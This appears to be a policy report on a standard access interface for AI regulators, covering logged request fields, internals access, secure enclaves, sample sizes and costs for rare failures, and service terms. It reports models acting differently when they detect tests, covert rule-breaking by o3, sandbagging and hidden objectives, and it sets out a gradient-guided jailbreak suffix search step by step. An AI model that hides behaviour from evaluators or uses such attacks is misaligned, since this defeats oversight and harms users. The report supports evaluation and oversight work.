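| Timestamp | Required | 1 Dec 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | 1 Dec 2026, 09:14:09 UTC |
| Signature | Required | Valid | Valid |

South's model answered correctly and North's didn't, but South's tool permissions mean that its model may have looked up the answer. Without the tool permissions field, the evaluator would have attributed the answer to the model's weights, when it might have come from a web page. North's log-probabilities put C at 40 per cent, but South returned none for comparison.

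The evaluator now gets South to turn off web search and sends both providers the full test of 200 questions. North's model answers 130 correctly, or 65 per cent, and South's answers 120, or 60 per cent. The safeguard field shows that South's input filter was still on and blocked 40 questions before they reached the model. Without that field, North's model would look slightly more knowledgeable. South's model correctly answered 120 of the 160 questions it received, so its score with the filter off could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if it failed all 40 blocked questions, to 80 per cent, if it got them all right. The two models can't be ranked until South runs the test again with the filter off.

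The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights and the configuration, so changing either changes the code. How the regulator can trust the code is a harder problem. The December version of North's model would have answered "C" four times in ten, so if the model answers "C" in March, the evaluator needs the fingerprint to know whether North has changed it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and a changed fingerprint could trigger that automatically.

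A seed fixes the random choices in sampling, so North can replay a disputed reply if the software and hardware process the request the same way. Using the same seed in two different models does not make their replies comparable. The timestamp lets the regulator match a reply to an update or a fault that day. The signature is a code that only the holder of North's secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone edits the record. Without the signature, North could later dispute what its server returned.

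The record should also distinguish between "off", "not supported" and "withheld", because a blank could mean any of these. South's log-probabilities, for example, might be missing because its software can't provide them or because South decided to withhold them from the regulator.

Published test scores already have missing and inconsistent details. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* found that Anthropic sometimes averaged its results over 5 trials and sometimes over 10 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question for o1, but of only 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it appeared to have stopped doing this and added tools. OpenAI warned readers not to compare results with and without tools, but it left out the number of trials for many of its scores.

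### The precedent in company accounts

Financial regulators faced a similar problem with company accounts, which used different names and layouts for the same quantities. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which grew out of a proposal by the American accountant Charles Hoffman in 1998, gives each figure a machine-readable tag. The tag comes from a taxonomy, a shared dictionary that defines terms such as total assets and links them to accounting rules. Each figure also comes with details such as the company, the date or period, the currency and the rounding. The taxonomy can also describe relationships between figures, so software can check that assets equal liabilities plus equity.

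American bank regulators adopted XBRL for quarterly bank reports in 2005. The following year, their coordinating council reported that the share of filings that were clean on arrival had risen from 66 to 95 per cent. Much of the gain came from requiring banks to run the regulators' checks before they filed. A model provider's server could apply a similar check by refusing to sign any record that lacks its safeguard settings.

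The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, phased in XBRL for listed companies from 2009. Anyone can now download one figure, such as annual revenue, for thousands of companies at once. Before XBRL, an analyst had to copy the numbers from each report or buy them from a firm that had already done so.

Filings were harder to compare where companies departed from the dictionary. The SEC lets a company create its own tag, called an extension, when no standard one fits. *Flex or Break?* (2011), a study of early filings by Roger Debreceny and colleagues, found that about 40 per cent of the extensions were unnecessary because an equivalent standard tag already existed. A program searching for the standard tag would miss those figures. Companies also made errors that valid tags don't correct, such as entering a loss as a profit or getting the scale wrong by a factor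 of a thousand.

Extensions were mostly not a problem for the bank reports because every bank fills in the same form and can't add lines. AI providers vary more than banks, so they would need some freedom to add fields. Without rules for these fields, one provider might report "safety mode: strict" and another "guard level: 2", and regulators couldn't tell whether the settings matched. The EU's version of XBRL for listed companies partly solves this problem by generally requiring a company that creates a tag to anchor it to the closest standard tag with a wider meaning. The interface could likewise require an AI provider to link "guard level: 2" to the standard fields for input and output filters and report the state of each.

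### A small core with extensions

AI testing changes faster than accounting. In its outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST avoided prescribing detailed methods because the field is changing so much. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that it may be hard to anticipate every kind of access an evaluator will need. A law that fixed the request format in 2023 would probably have had no field for reasoning traces and only a crude description of agents.

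A new model can lack even basic API settings. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, their API fixed the temperature and returned no log-probabilities. A regulator whose tests changed the temperature or used log-probabilities would have had to rewrite those tests or get OpenAI to restore the settings.

Rapid change in how models work is a good reason to keep the format out of statute, but a weaker reason to have no format. The parts that change fastest could go into extensions, each with an owner and a version number, around a small core that changes rarely. The core would contain the prompt and system prompt, sampling settings, safeguard state, tool calls, output, fingerprint, timestamp and signature. Log-probabilities and reasoning traces could begin as extensions that large providers must support, since models differ in how they produce them. A server that could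 not handle part of a request would have to reply "not supported" rather than ignore that part and answer anyway, because otherwise the evaluator would think she had run a test that never took place.

New versions would still interrupt comparisons over time. The regulator could reduce this problem by running both the old and new formats on one of the fixed models. Somebody would also have to maintain the vocabulary. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a dedicated body to keep evaluation standards under the AI Act up to date. Another candidate is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in which nine countries and the EU work on shared testing methods. It completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, and UK AISI expects this kind of agreement to make evaluations easier to compare.

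Some of the software already exists. In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, an open-source program for testing language models. An Inspect test has a set of questions, a procedure for putting them to the model (which may include tools and many steps) and a method of scoring the answers. Inspect translates the same test into the formats of different providers' APIs and can run an agent's commands in an isolated environment. It logs the settings, messages, tool calls and scores. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people who submit new tests to include these logs as evidence that a frontier model or a human can complete at least one example. They must also check the logs by hand for API errors and broken tools, which could make a model look weaker than it is.

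Inspect would make a good base for the evaluator's half of the interface, and a regulator that adopted it could reuse many existing tests. However, it runs on the tester's side and can record only what a provider's API sends back. If South leaves a filter on and doesn't disclose it, the Inspect log will contain a refusal and no explanation. Inspect also can't supply seeds or log-probabilities, which some providers' APIs don't support. The provider's server would have to add the fingerprint, safeguard settings and signature to each reply, and companies are unlikely to do so in a common format unless a regulator requires it.

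## Access to activations, gradients and fine-tuning

A provider can let a regulator work with a model's internals without giving it a copy of the weights. The regulator writes a small program, and the provider's servers run it alongside the model and return only permitted results. Sending all the internal values would be slow and risky. If a model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 values per token in each, a reply of 1,000 tokens produces a billion activations, or about 2 gigabytes of data, and the regulator often needs only one number calculated from them.

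### A precedent from drug safety

American drug regulators have long worked this way. In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set up a system for monitoring medicines already on sale, using the health records of at least 100 million people by 2012. The resulting system, Sentinel, began as a pilot in 2009 and leaves the records with insurers and health systems. Copying them into a government database would have alarmed patients and the companies that held the data.

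Each of these data partners converts its records into a common format. When the FDA wants to know, for instance, whether a new blood thinner causes more bleeding than an old one, a coordinating centre writes one program and sends it to the partners. They run it behind their own firewalls, check the output and return mostly counts and summaries, which the centre combines.

The common format lets one program work everywhere. AI models would need something similar because they have different numbers of layers. In experiments on four language models, Goyal and colleagues identified most layers by relative depth, such as 80 per cent of the way through the network. A standard could do the same, so the evaluator wouldn't have to learn how many layers a provider's model has.

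Sentinel also shows a drawback of working from summaries. An early analysis found less bleeding among new users of dabigatran, a blood thinner, than among new users of warfarin, an older one. A later FDA study of Medicare patients adjusted for differences between the two groups and found more gastrointestinal bleeding with dabigatran. The first program counted correctly but didn't account for which patients doctors chose for each drug. An evaluator who never sees the underlying data needs time to send a second program when the first result looks odd.

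### A working system for language models

Researchers already study open-weight models like this. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming tool, NNsight, and a hosting service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports. NNsight converts a researcher's code into a list of operations, each marked with the points where it connects to the model's own calculation. NDIF runs these operations as the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

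In one example, a researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, the words "The truth is the". Three lines of code set three neurons in one layer to 10 and save the output. The change makes the model produce a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". Because the request doesn't permanently alter the model, many researchers can share one running copy.

The service doesn't host closed models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could adopt its design without revealing their weights. They also describe Garçon, a system Anthropic built by 2021 so that its researchers could inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. At least one frontier company therefore built much of the necessary software for its staff years ago. Garçon runs any code a researcher writes, which is reasonable for trusted employees but would be hard to police if outsiders used it. If requests were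 limited to a list of known operations, a provider could check them automatically.

### Three requests, step by step

In the earlier example, a fictional provider's model, North's, answered 130 of 200 virology questions correctly. Suppose the evaluator suspects that it could do better. (The figures in these three requests are invented.)

She starts with an activation request that contains two programs. The first trains a new probe, because each model arranges its internal values differently and a probe trained on another model won't work. It runs 1,000 replies, already labelled honest or dishonest, through North's model, averages each reply's activations at 90 per cent depth and fits a small classifier to the averages. The second program sends the model the 200 virology questions and scores each reply with the probe. North's server checks that the programs contain only permitted operations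 and return only one score per question, then runs them. If the 70 wrong answers average 0.8 on the dishonesty scale and the 130 right answers average 0.1, she has good reason to investigate further, though the scores don't prove that the model withheld anything.

Next she tests whether any wording can defeat the model's refusal training. She chooses a question the model refuses and asks the server to find 20 tokens that, when added to the end of the question, make the reply begin "Sure, here is". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, testing every way to change just one of the 20 would take about 2 million runs, but gradients let the server rank the changes roughly after one run. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how small changes to those numbers would affect the probability of the desired opening. The server uses this to find real tokens that should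 raise the probability, tests 500 swaps, keeps the best and repeats. After 300 rounds it has tested 150,000 candidates. It returns the best string and how often it worked, and the gradients stay on the server.

For her third request, a fine-tuning job, she uploads 500 solved virology problems, none from her test. The server trains a small set of extra weights on them without changing the original weights, reruns the 200-question test and deletes the extra weights. The score rises from 65 to 85 per cent. Since practice with the question format might explain the rise, she repeats the job with 500 history problems in the same format, and the score reaches only 67 per cent. If the virology problems didn't supply the missing facts, the original model probably already contained many of the answers.

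Companies already sell fine-tuning access to their models. By 2024, for example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API. But a regulator would need the provider to accept training material that it would normally reject as dangerous.

### Protecting the model and the test

Even small results can reveal something about a model if an evaluator collects enough of them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that someone who received the products of weights and activations might be able to reconstruct the weights. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate. Automatic limits on operations and output size could settle most cases faster.

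Without a law, the developer decides which queries to allow. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe trials of PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets outsiders run approved code on data they can't see. Researchers used it to study the video platform Dailymotion and found that its recommendations didn't disproportionately favour suggestive videos. In every trial the owner could refuse any question, so Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop. Sentinel's data partners can also decline a query. A mandatory interface would remove the option to refuse but could still let the provider check results for leaks.

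Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that most proposals for secure audits, including those of Casper and colleagues, protect the developer's model but leave the evaluator's questions exposed on the developer's servers. A developer that has seen the questions might train on them, perhaps by accident, and the next model's score would then mean little.

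A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, can protect both the developer's data and the regulator's. It is an area of a chip that encrypts the data it is working on and can sign a statement identifying the software it is running. Each side checks the statement and approves the code before uploading its data. The company that owns the machine can't read either side's data.

The first trial mostly tested whether two organisations could agree on what to run. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how in 2024 Anthropic and the UK institute put five biology questions to GPT-2, an old public model used in place of a secret one. The exercise took 28 minutes. The transfer and computing took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest writing and approving the job. A common request format could remove much of that work.

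In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) called it the first of its kind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with dangerous prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the protection increases the amount of computation by less than 5 per cent.

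The trial still required some trust in Google. Outsiders couldn't inspect all of the code because some of it was too difficult to rebuild from open components, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the statement about the software. The model ran on one chip, whereas the largest models need many.

The enclave trials protected a closed model but exchanged only prompts and replies, while the research service provides internals for open models. Trask and colleagues' next steps include software that would hide a model's architecture from evaluators. Until one system provides internals and protects a closed model, a regulator could save its most secret questions for the enclave and use questions it is willing to reveal when it needs activations or gradients.

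### Why replies may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argued for white-box audits in 2024, when the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had used black-box access and limited documents. They argued that a finite set of prompts can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. Gradient-guided searches find failures that testers would miss, often in strings that look like gibberish, and fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training only suppressed.

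They also argued that a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers that way. This is better evidence than a set of innocuous replies, but its strength depends on how many classifiers the auditor tried.

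*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with AVERI, argues for such access mainly because of evaluation awareness. A deceptive model that recognizes a test could behave well only while being tested, and its replies alone wouldn't expose the deception. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from better access, but data supports its concern.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Its tests of the model found written signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8 per cent, and unwritten signs at 6.5 per cent using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. An evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of the evaluation awareness detected. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, gives a white-box rate of about 29 per cent for its audit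 scenarios. The figures probably come from different tests or methods, so a regulator shouldn't treat any one of them as a fixed property of the model.

An experiment with OpenAI's o3 shows that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. When Apollo and OpenAI removed thoughts about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The experiment required only the ability to edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there, without access to activations, so editing is one of the easiest useful features to add to an interface.

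The link between a model's awareness of being tested and its behavior isn't always so clear. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of alignment testing in 14 per cent of samples. Within a single test scenario, awareness had no consistent relationship with behavior. GPT-5 seemed to behave better overall when it was aware, but this pattern came from differences between the scenarios. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested so often that Apollo didn't think its preliminary tests provided much evidence about the model's alignment either way.

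Anthropic also tried suppressing Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested, a technique known as steering. The model became more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Even when steered, it misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) warns that strong steering can degrade a model's general performance. An evaluator should therefore also steer the model equally hard in a random direction and check whether it misbehaves just as much.

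The GPT-5 and Mythos findings show that the effect of awareness on black-box results depends on the model and the behaviour. They don't support the assumption, which Apollo Research advises evaluators to make, that the effect is always material. An evaluator who can see only replies has little chance of measuring it. OpenAI cautioned in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

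### How much internals improve an audit

Goyal and colleagues measured what deeper access adds by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was, and ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. Comparing combinations that performed equally well shows how much extra data or computing can make up for less access.

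In the first task, the auditor estimated how much a classifier's average prediction differed between two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data for this task. With a reasonably large auditor, increasing the number of queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected, because the auditor was comparing two average outputs, and averages are more accurate with more outputs.

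The second task was to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose a similar input that would produce the opposite answer. They measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the auditor gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

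An auditor that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained more information about which input the classifier had actually processed. A developer that serves a different model poses a separate problem.

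For lie detection, the researchers used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive that the auditor couldn't see. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The average results show how far data can replace access:

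| Transcripts for training the auditor | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Auditors with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, and using an auditor 25 times larger added at most 0.035. From the reply text alone, auditors scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where deeper layers continued to help. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore give auditors of Mistral too little access.

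A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of lies and flags 5 per cent of honest replies. Among 10,000 replies containing 100 lies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies.

The auditors did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training, such as denying knowledge to a user who stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the auditors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often made this problem worse, and more access sometimes did too. The auditors may have learned partly to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lied for another reason. A regulator looking for sandbagging would face the same problem, because it has few confirmed examples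 to train a probe on.

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third covered one way of auditing open models much less capable than frontier models. The experiments also didn't test fine-tuning, steering or gradient-guided search, so they provide little evidence on whether a regulator needs those methods.

Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. This result supports deeper access, although the training data may have helped as much as the weights.

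### What to require by default

Large providers should have to support all these requests in advance, since adding gradient access or fine-tuning to a server during an investigation could take too long. The regulator's right to make these requests could still depend on the circumstances.

| Request | When the regulator may use it |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | By default |
| Editing the model's reasoning and letting it continue | By default |
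| Probe scores from one layer near the output | By default |
| Scores from deeper layers | If the late layer is uninformative for this model, or responses may belong to different inputs |
| Fine-tuning | If a score is unexpectedly low, or a release depends on a low score |
| Gradient-guided search | If the provider relies on the model's refusals to show that it is safe |
| Steering | If there are signs of evaluation awareness, or the provider used steering in its own tests |
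| Raw activations | If the provider's server can't run the necessary analysis |

The default requests reveal relatively little about the model. Log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size, but the provider can limit how many it returns. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and compressed them to 256 numbers for the probe, and their auditors still performed well on familiar lies. A provider could therefore release a compressed summary, or only the probe's score, without revealing the width of its layers.

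Fine-tuning is the hardest case. Apollo Research wants it included in minimum access, whereas Charnock and colleagues place custom forms of it in the highest of their three access levels. It is one of the better ways to find out whether a model is hiding an ability. But it costs more than prompting and can create a copy more dangerous than the original, and testing a helpful-only version can already answer many of the same questions. Requiring evaluators to give a reason for fine-tuning seems proportionate, provided that an unexpectedly low score is enough and they don't first have to prove sandbagging.

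Apollo Research also proposes that outside evaluators get whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. This is a sensible addition to the list, because evaluation methods will change faster than any table can be updated. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for in-house evaluators to have access to activations and gradients where appropriate.

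Giving grounds for a request would add little paperwork in the EU, where the Commission must already state the purpose of an evaluation. But a provider shouldn't be able to block a fine-tuning request by citing a reassuring probe result, because a probe trained to detect one kind of lie can easily miss another.

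## How many queries, how fast and at whose cost

Goyal, Cen and Ho found that extra queries sometimes improve an audit more than deeper access does. Rare failures are a clear case. An agent that deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 runs will probably get through a few hundred test runs without doing it. If customers start a million runs a day, it will delete files about 100 times a day.

### Ruling out a rare failure

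Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a failure rate of p or more. If the true rate is p, a single run goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants that probability to be at most 5 per cent, so that a model this bad would rarely produce a clean result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs. Public test sets are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, rules out only rates above 1 in 174.

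The evaluator should budget for more than the minimum of 30,000 runs. A model that fails on average once in 30,000 runs is three times better than she requires, yet it would fail at least once in about 63 per cent of tests of that length. After one failure in 30,000 runs, she can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 6,300. She would need about 47,000 runs with a single failure to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. She should decide before the test when she will add runs, because adding them until the result looks good makes her more likely to pass a model that fails too often.

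The formula also assumes independent runs, but test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 30,000 runs are then equivalent to about 16,000 independent ones and can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 5,300. Even a large, varied sample measures the failure rate only for the kinds of prompts it contains, so an evaluator who wants the rate in public use needs prompts similar to those the public writes.

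### What 30,000 runs cost

An agent run uses far more text than a single question. At 200,000 tokens each, 30,000 runs come to 6 billion tokens. To finish the runs in five days, the provider's servers must process about 13,900 tokens a second, or 833,000 a minute.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table shows how the cost rises as the failure gets rarer.

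| Failure rate to rule out | Runs | Tokens | Tokens per minute over five days | Price if all input | Price if all output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 60 million | 8,300 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600 million | 83,000 | $4,800 | $24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 billion | 833,000 | $48,000 | $240,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 60 billion | 8.3 million | $480,000 | $2.4 million |

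The 6 billion tokens cost $86,400 if four-fifths of them are input. An agent also rereads its transcript at every step, and the provider charges a reduced rate of $0.20 per million tokens for text it has already stored. Rereading an average of 100,000 tokens at each of fifty steps would add $30,000 across all the runs. Storing the text also costs money, so $120,000 is a reasonable estimate for the whole test. Anthropic processed requests to its previous models at half price when customers submitted them in batches and waited for the results. Batching would suit separate questions better than agent runs, which would need a new batch after every step.

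### Finding a failure with fewer queries

An evaluator who chooses her prompts, or adapts each one to the last reply, may find a failure within a few hundred attempts. She can't use that result to estimate how often users will encounter the failure, because she looked where failures were likely and most users don't. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an evaluator searching this way can find failures too unlikely ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

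When an expert sends 100 prompts, each shaped by the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. But that trial can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose that a campaign of attacks breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. In Kaur's example, a fixed test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts needs about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. These percentages are illustrative. A real evaluator would have to measure them, and could estimate the 90 per cent figure by running the campaign against an older model with a known weakness.

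Importance sampling estimates a model's failure rate from deliberately chosen samples. The evaluator makes a version of the model that fails more often, samples its replies, and weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered version are harmful, and each was 1/2,000 as likely under the original. Their weights add up to 100/2,000, or 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives a rate of 1 in 10,000.

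In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used steering to make the altered version and matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. They also showed that repeated sampling finds harmful answers that a single reply can miss. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of 313 dangerous questions harmfully when they took only its most predictable reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 replies per question, it answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once.

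Each estimate applies to one prompt, and harmless rewording sometimes changed it by several orders of magnitude. The method needs log-probabilities and steering, so deeper access reduces the number of queries required. It can fail badly if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harm that the original produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how a few very large weights can then dominate the estimate. Long agent runs would probably make this worse, because each weight is the product of one ratio per token.

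*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that leaves the model unaltered. The method shifts the sampling budget towards partial replies that seem likely to lead to the rare event. A provider could support this by letting the evaluator continue from a partial reply.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that a small test hadn't produced. They estimated how likely each prompt was to elicit the bad behaviour, then studied how the worst prompt's probability grew as they added prompts. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts elicits it once in 10^6 attempts and the worst of 1,000 once in 10^4.5, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 100,000 will elicit the behaviour about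 once in 340 attempts. The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in each test.

In a test that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. This is accurate enough to help a regulator decide where to test more heavily, but too rough to certify that a model meets a limit. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and attackers have good reason to try different ones.

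For agents, an evaluator can sometimes avoid running a whole dangerous task by testing its stages separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task with four stages, where an agent fails ten times at each. If failing at any later stage sends the agent back to the start, those 40 results support a claim, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing within 169 stage attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. The claim also assumes the agent never does better in real use than from the evaluator's prepared starting points, and the test can't check this.

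### Why an ordinary account won't do

Anthropic's *Rate limits* page lists three sets of standard limits for Fable 5.2. The lowest allows 500,000 input and 100,000 output tokens a minute, and the highest allows 4 million and 800,000. If one-fifth of its tokens were output, the 30,000-run test would take a little over eight days at the lowest limits. At the highest limits, it would use about a fifth of one customer's allowance.

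Spending caps are a worse obstacle. New customers on the Start tier can spend $500 a month, so a $120,000 test would take 20 years. The Scale tier's $200,000 cap would allow the test, but Anthropic describes its limits as maximum usage, "not guaranteed minimums". A test planned for five days could therefore be interrupted on the second day by a lack of server capacity.

OpenAI also limits how quickly a customer's traffic can grow. Above 1 million input tokens a minute, it advises customers to increase traffic by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. The 300,000-run test would need about 75 minutes to get from that rate to full speed, a small delay in a five-day test.

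Usage policies matter more for tests of dangerous capabilities. Providers generally forbid customers to seek help with weapons or cyberattacks and can suspend accounts that keep trying. Thirty thousand such attempts look like abuse, even if a regulator makes them. Anthropic also sends many of Fable 5.2's biology and cybersecurity queries to weaker models. If a third of an evaluator's 30,000 runs were rerouted this way, 20,000 clean runs on Fable itself would rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,700. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research. A regulator's account would need that protection, plus a technical exemption from automatic bans and rerouting.

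Providers have good reasons to limit ordinary customers' use. OpenAI cites abuse, fair access and server load. Companies also worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a better one's replies. Finout's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5 pricing benchmarks* reports that Fable 5 had a filter for suspected distillation. Six billion tokens of agent transcripts would be useful training data, so a provider could fairly demand strict rules on how evaluators store and use them. Capacity is a weaker objection to a test that uses a fifth of one large customer's allowance, though the 300,000-run version would need about twice that customer's output limit.

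More time also reduces the load. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 working days for most outside evaluations. Spread over 20 working days, or 28 calendar days, the 30,000-run test needs only 149,000 tokens a minute, which is within Anthropic's lowest limits. But the evaluator would then have no time left to investigate a failure or repeat a faulty test.

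### Equal service in open banking

European banking law has already dealt with companies required to provide access they might prefer not to offer. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) let licensed payment and budgeting firms access bank accounts with the customers' consent. A bank could build a dedicated interface for these firms, but because some of them competed with the bank, it had an incentive to make the interface slow or unreliable.

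The detailed rules took effect in September 2019. The version in the British financial regulator's handbook, FCA's *Article 32 Obligations for a dedicated interface*, requires the interface to always match the availability, performance and support of the bank's own online channel. Banks must also set service targets at least as strict as those for their customers and publish quarterly statistics. For example, the British bank OakNorth's *REP020 2025 Q4 FCA Performance and Availability report* (2026) has daily columns for uptime, downtime, response times and errors. On the first 12 days of the quarter, the bank's customer channel was up 100 per cent of the time and took between 320 and 358 milliseconds to respond.

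The EU rules also required a fallback. If five requests in a row went unanswered for 30 seconds, firms could presume the interface was down and use the customer channel instead. National authorities could exempt a bank from the fallback requirement if its dedicated interface met certain quality conditions.

Parity proved hard to supervise. The European Banking Authority received a question from a national authority about which period the statistics should cover. It also received a question about how authorities should monitor and stress-test the interfaces to make sure they matched the customer channel. In *PSD3 and PSR published*, the law firm Matheson lists inconsistent implementation between countries and "uneven open banking performance" among PSD2's persistent problems. Uptime is also an incomplete measure, since an interface can respond instantly and still make a customer log in more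 often than necessary.

The EU's replacement rules are more specific. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* says banks must maintain a dedicated interface, with some exceptions. Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR* adds that the EBA will write technical standards on performance, uptime and fallback. Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era* describes a ban on reaching accounts through the customer channel and a list of prohibited obstacles, including unnecessary repeat authentication.

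Member states' ambassadors approved the agreement on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The software vendor Finologee expected the rules to be published in the second half of the year and most provisions to apply 21 months after they enter into force. Banks would therefore have until at least 2028 to comply.

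### Service terms for a regulator

Parity would be a sensible minimum for AI providers too. If paying customers get replies in two seconds, the regulator shouldn't wait ten. But parity with an ordinary customer would subject the regulator to that customer's spending cap and filters, so a standard needs fixed minimums as well. The Commission can already set latency and throughput in an access decision, and a standard could supply the default values. The values below are suggestions for the 30,000-run test.

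| Term | Suggested minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
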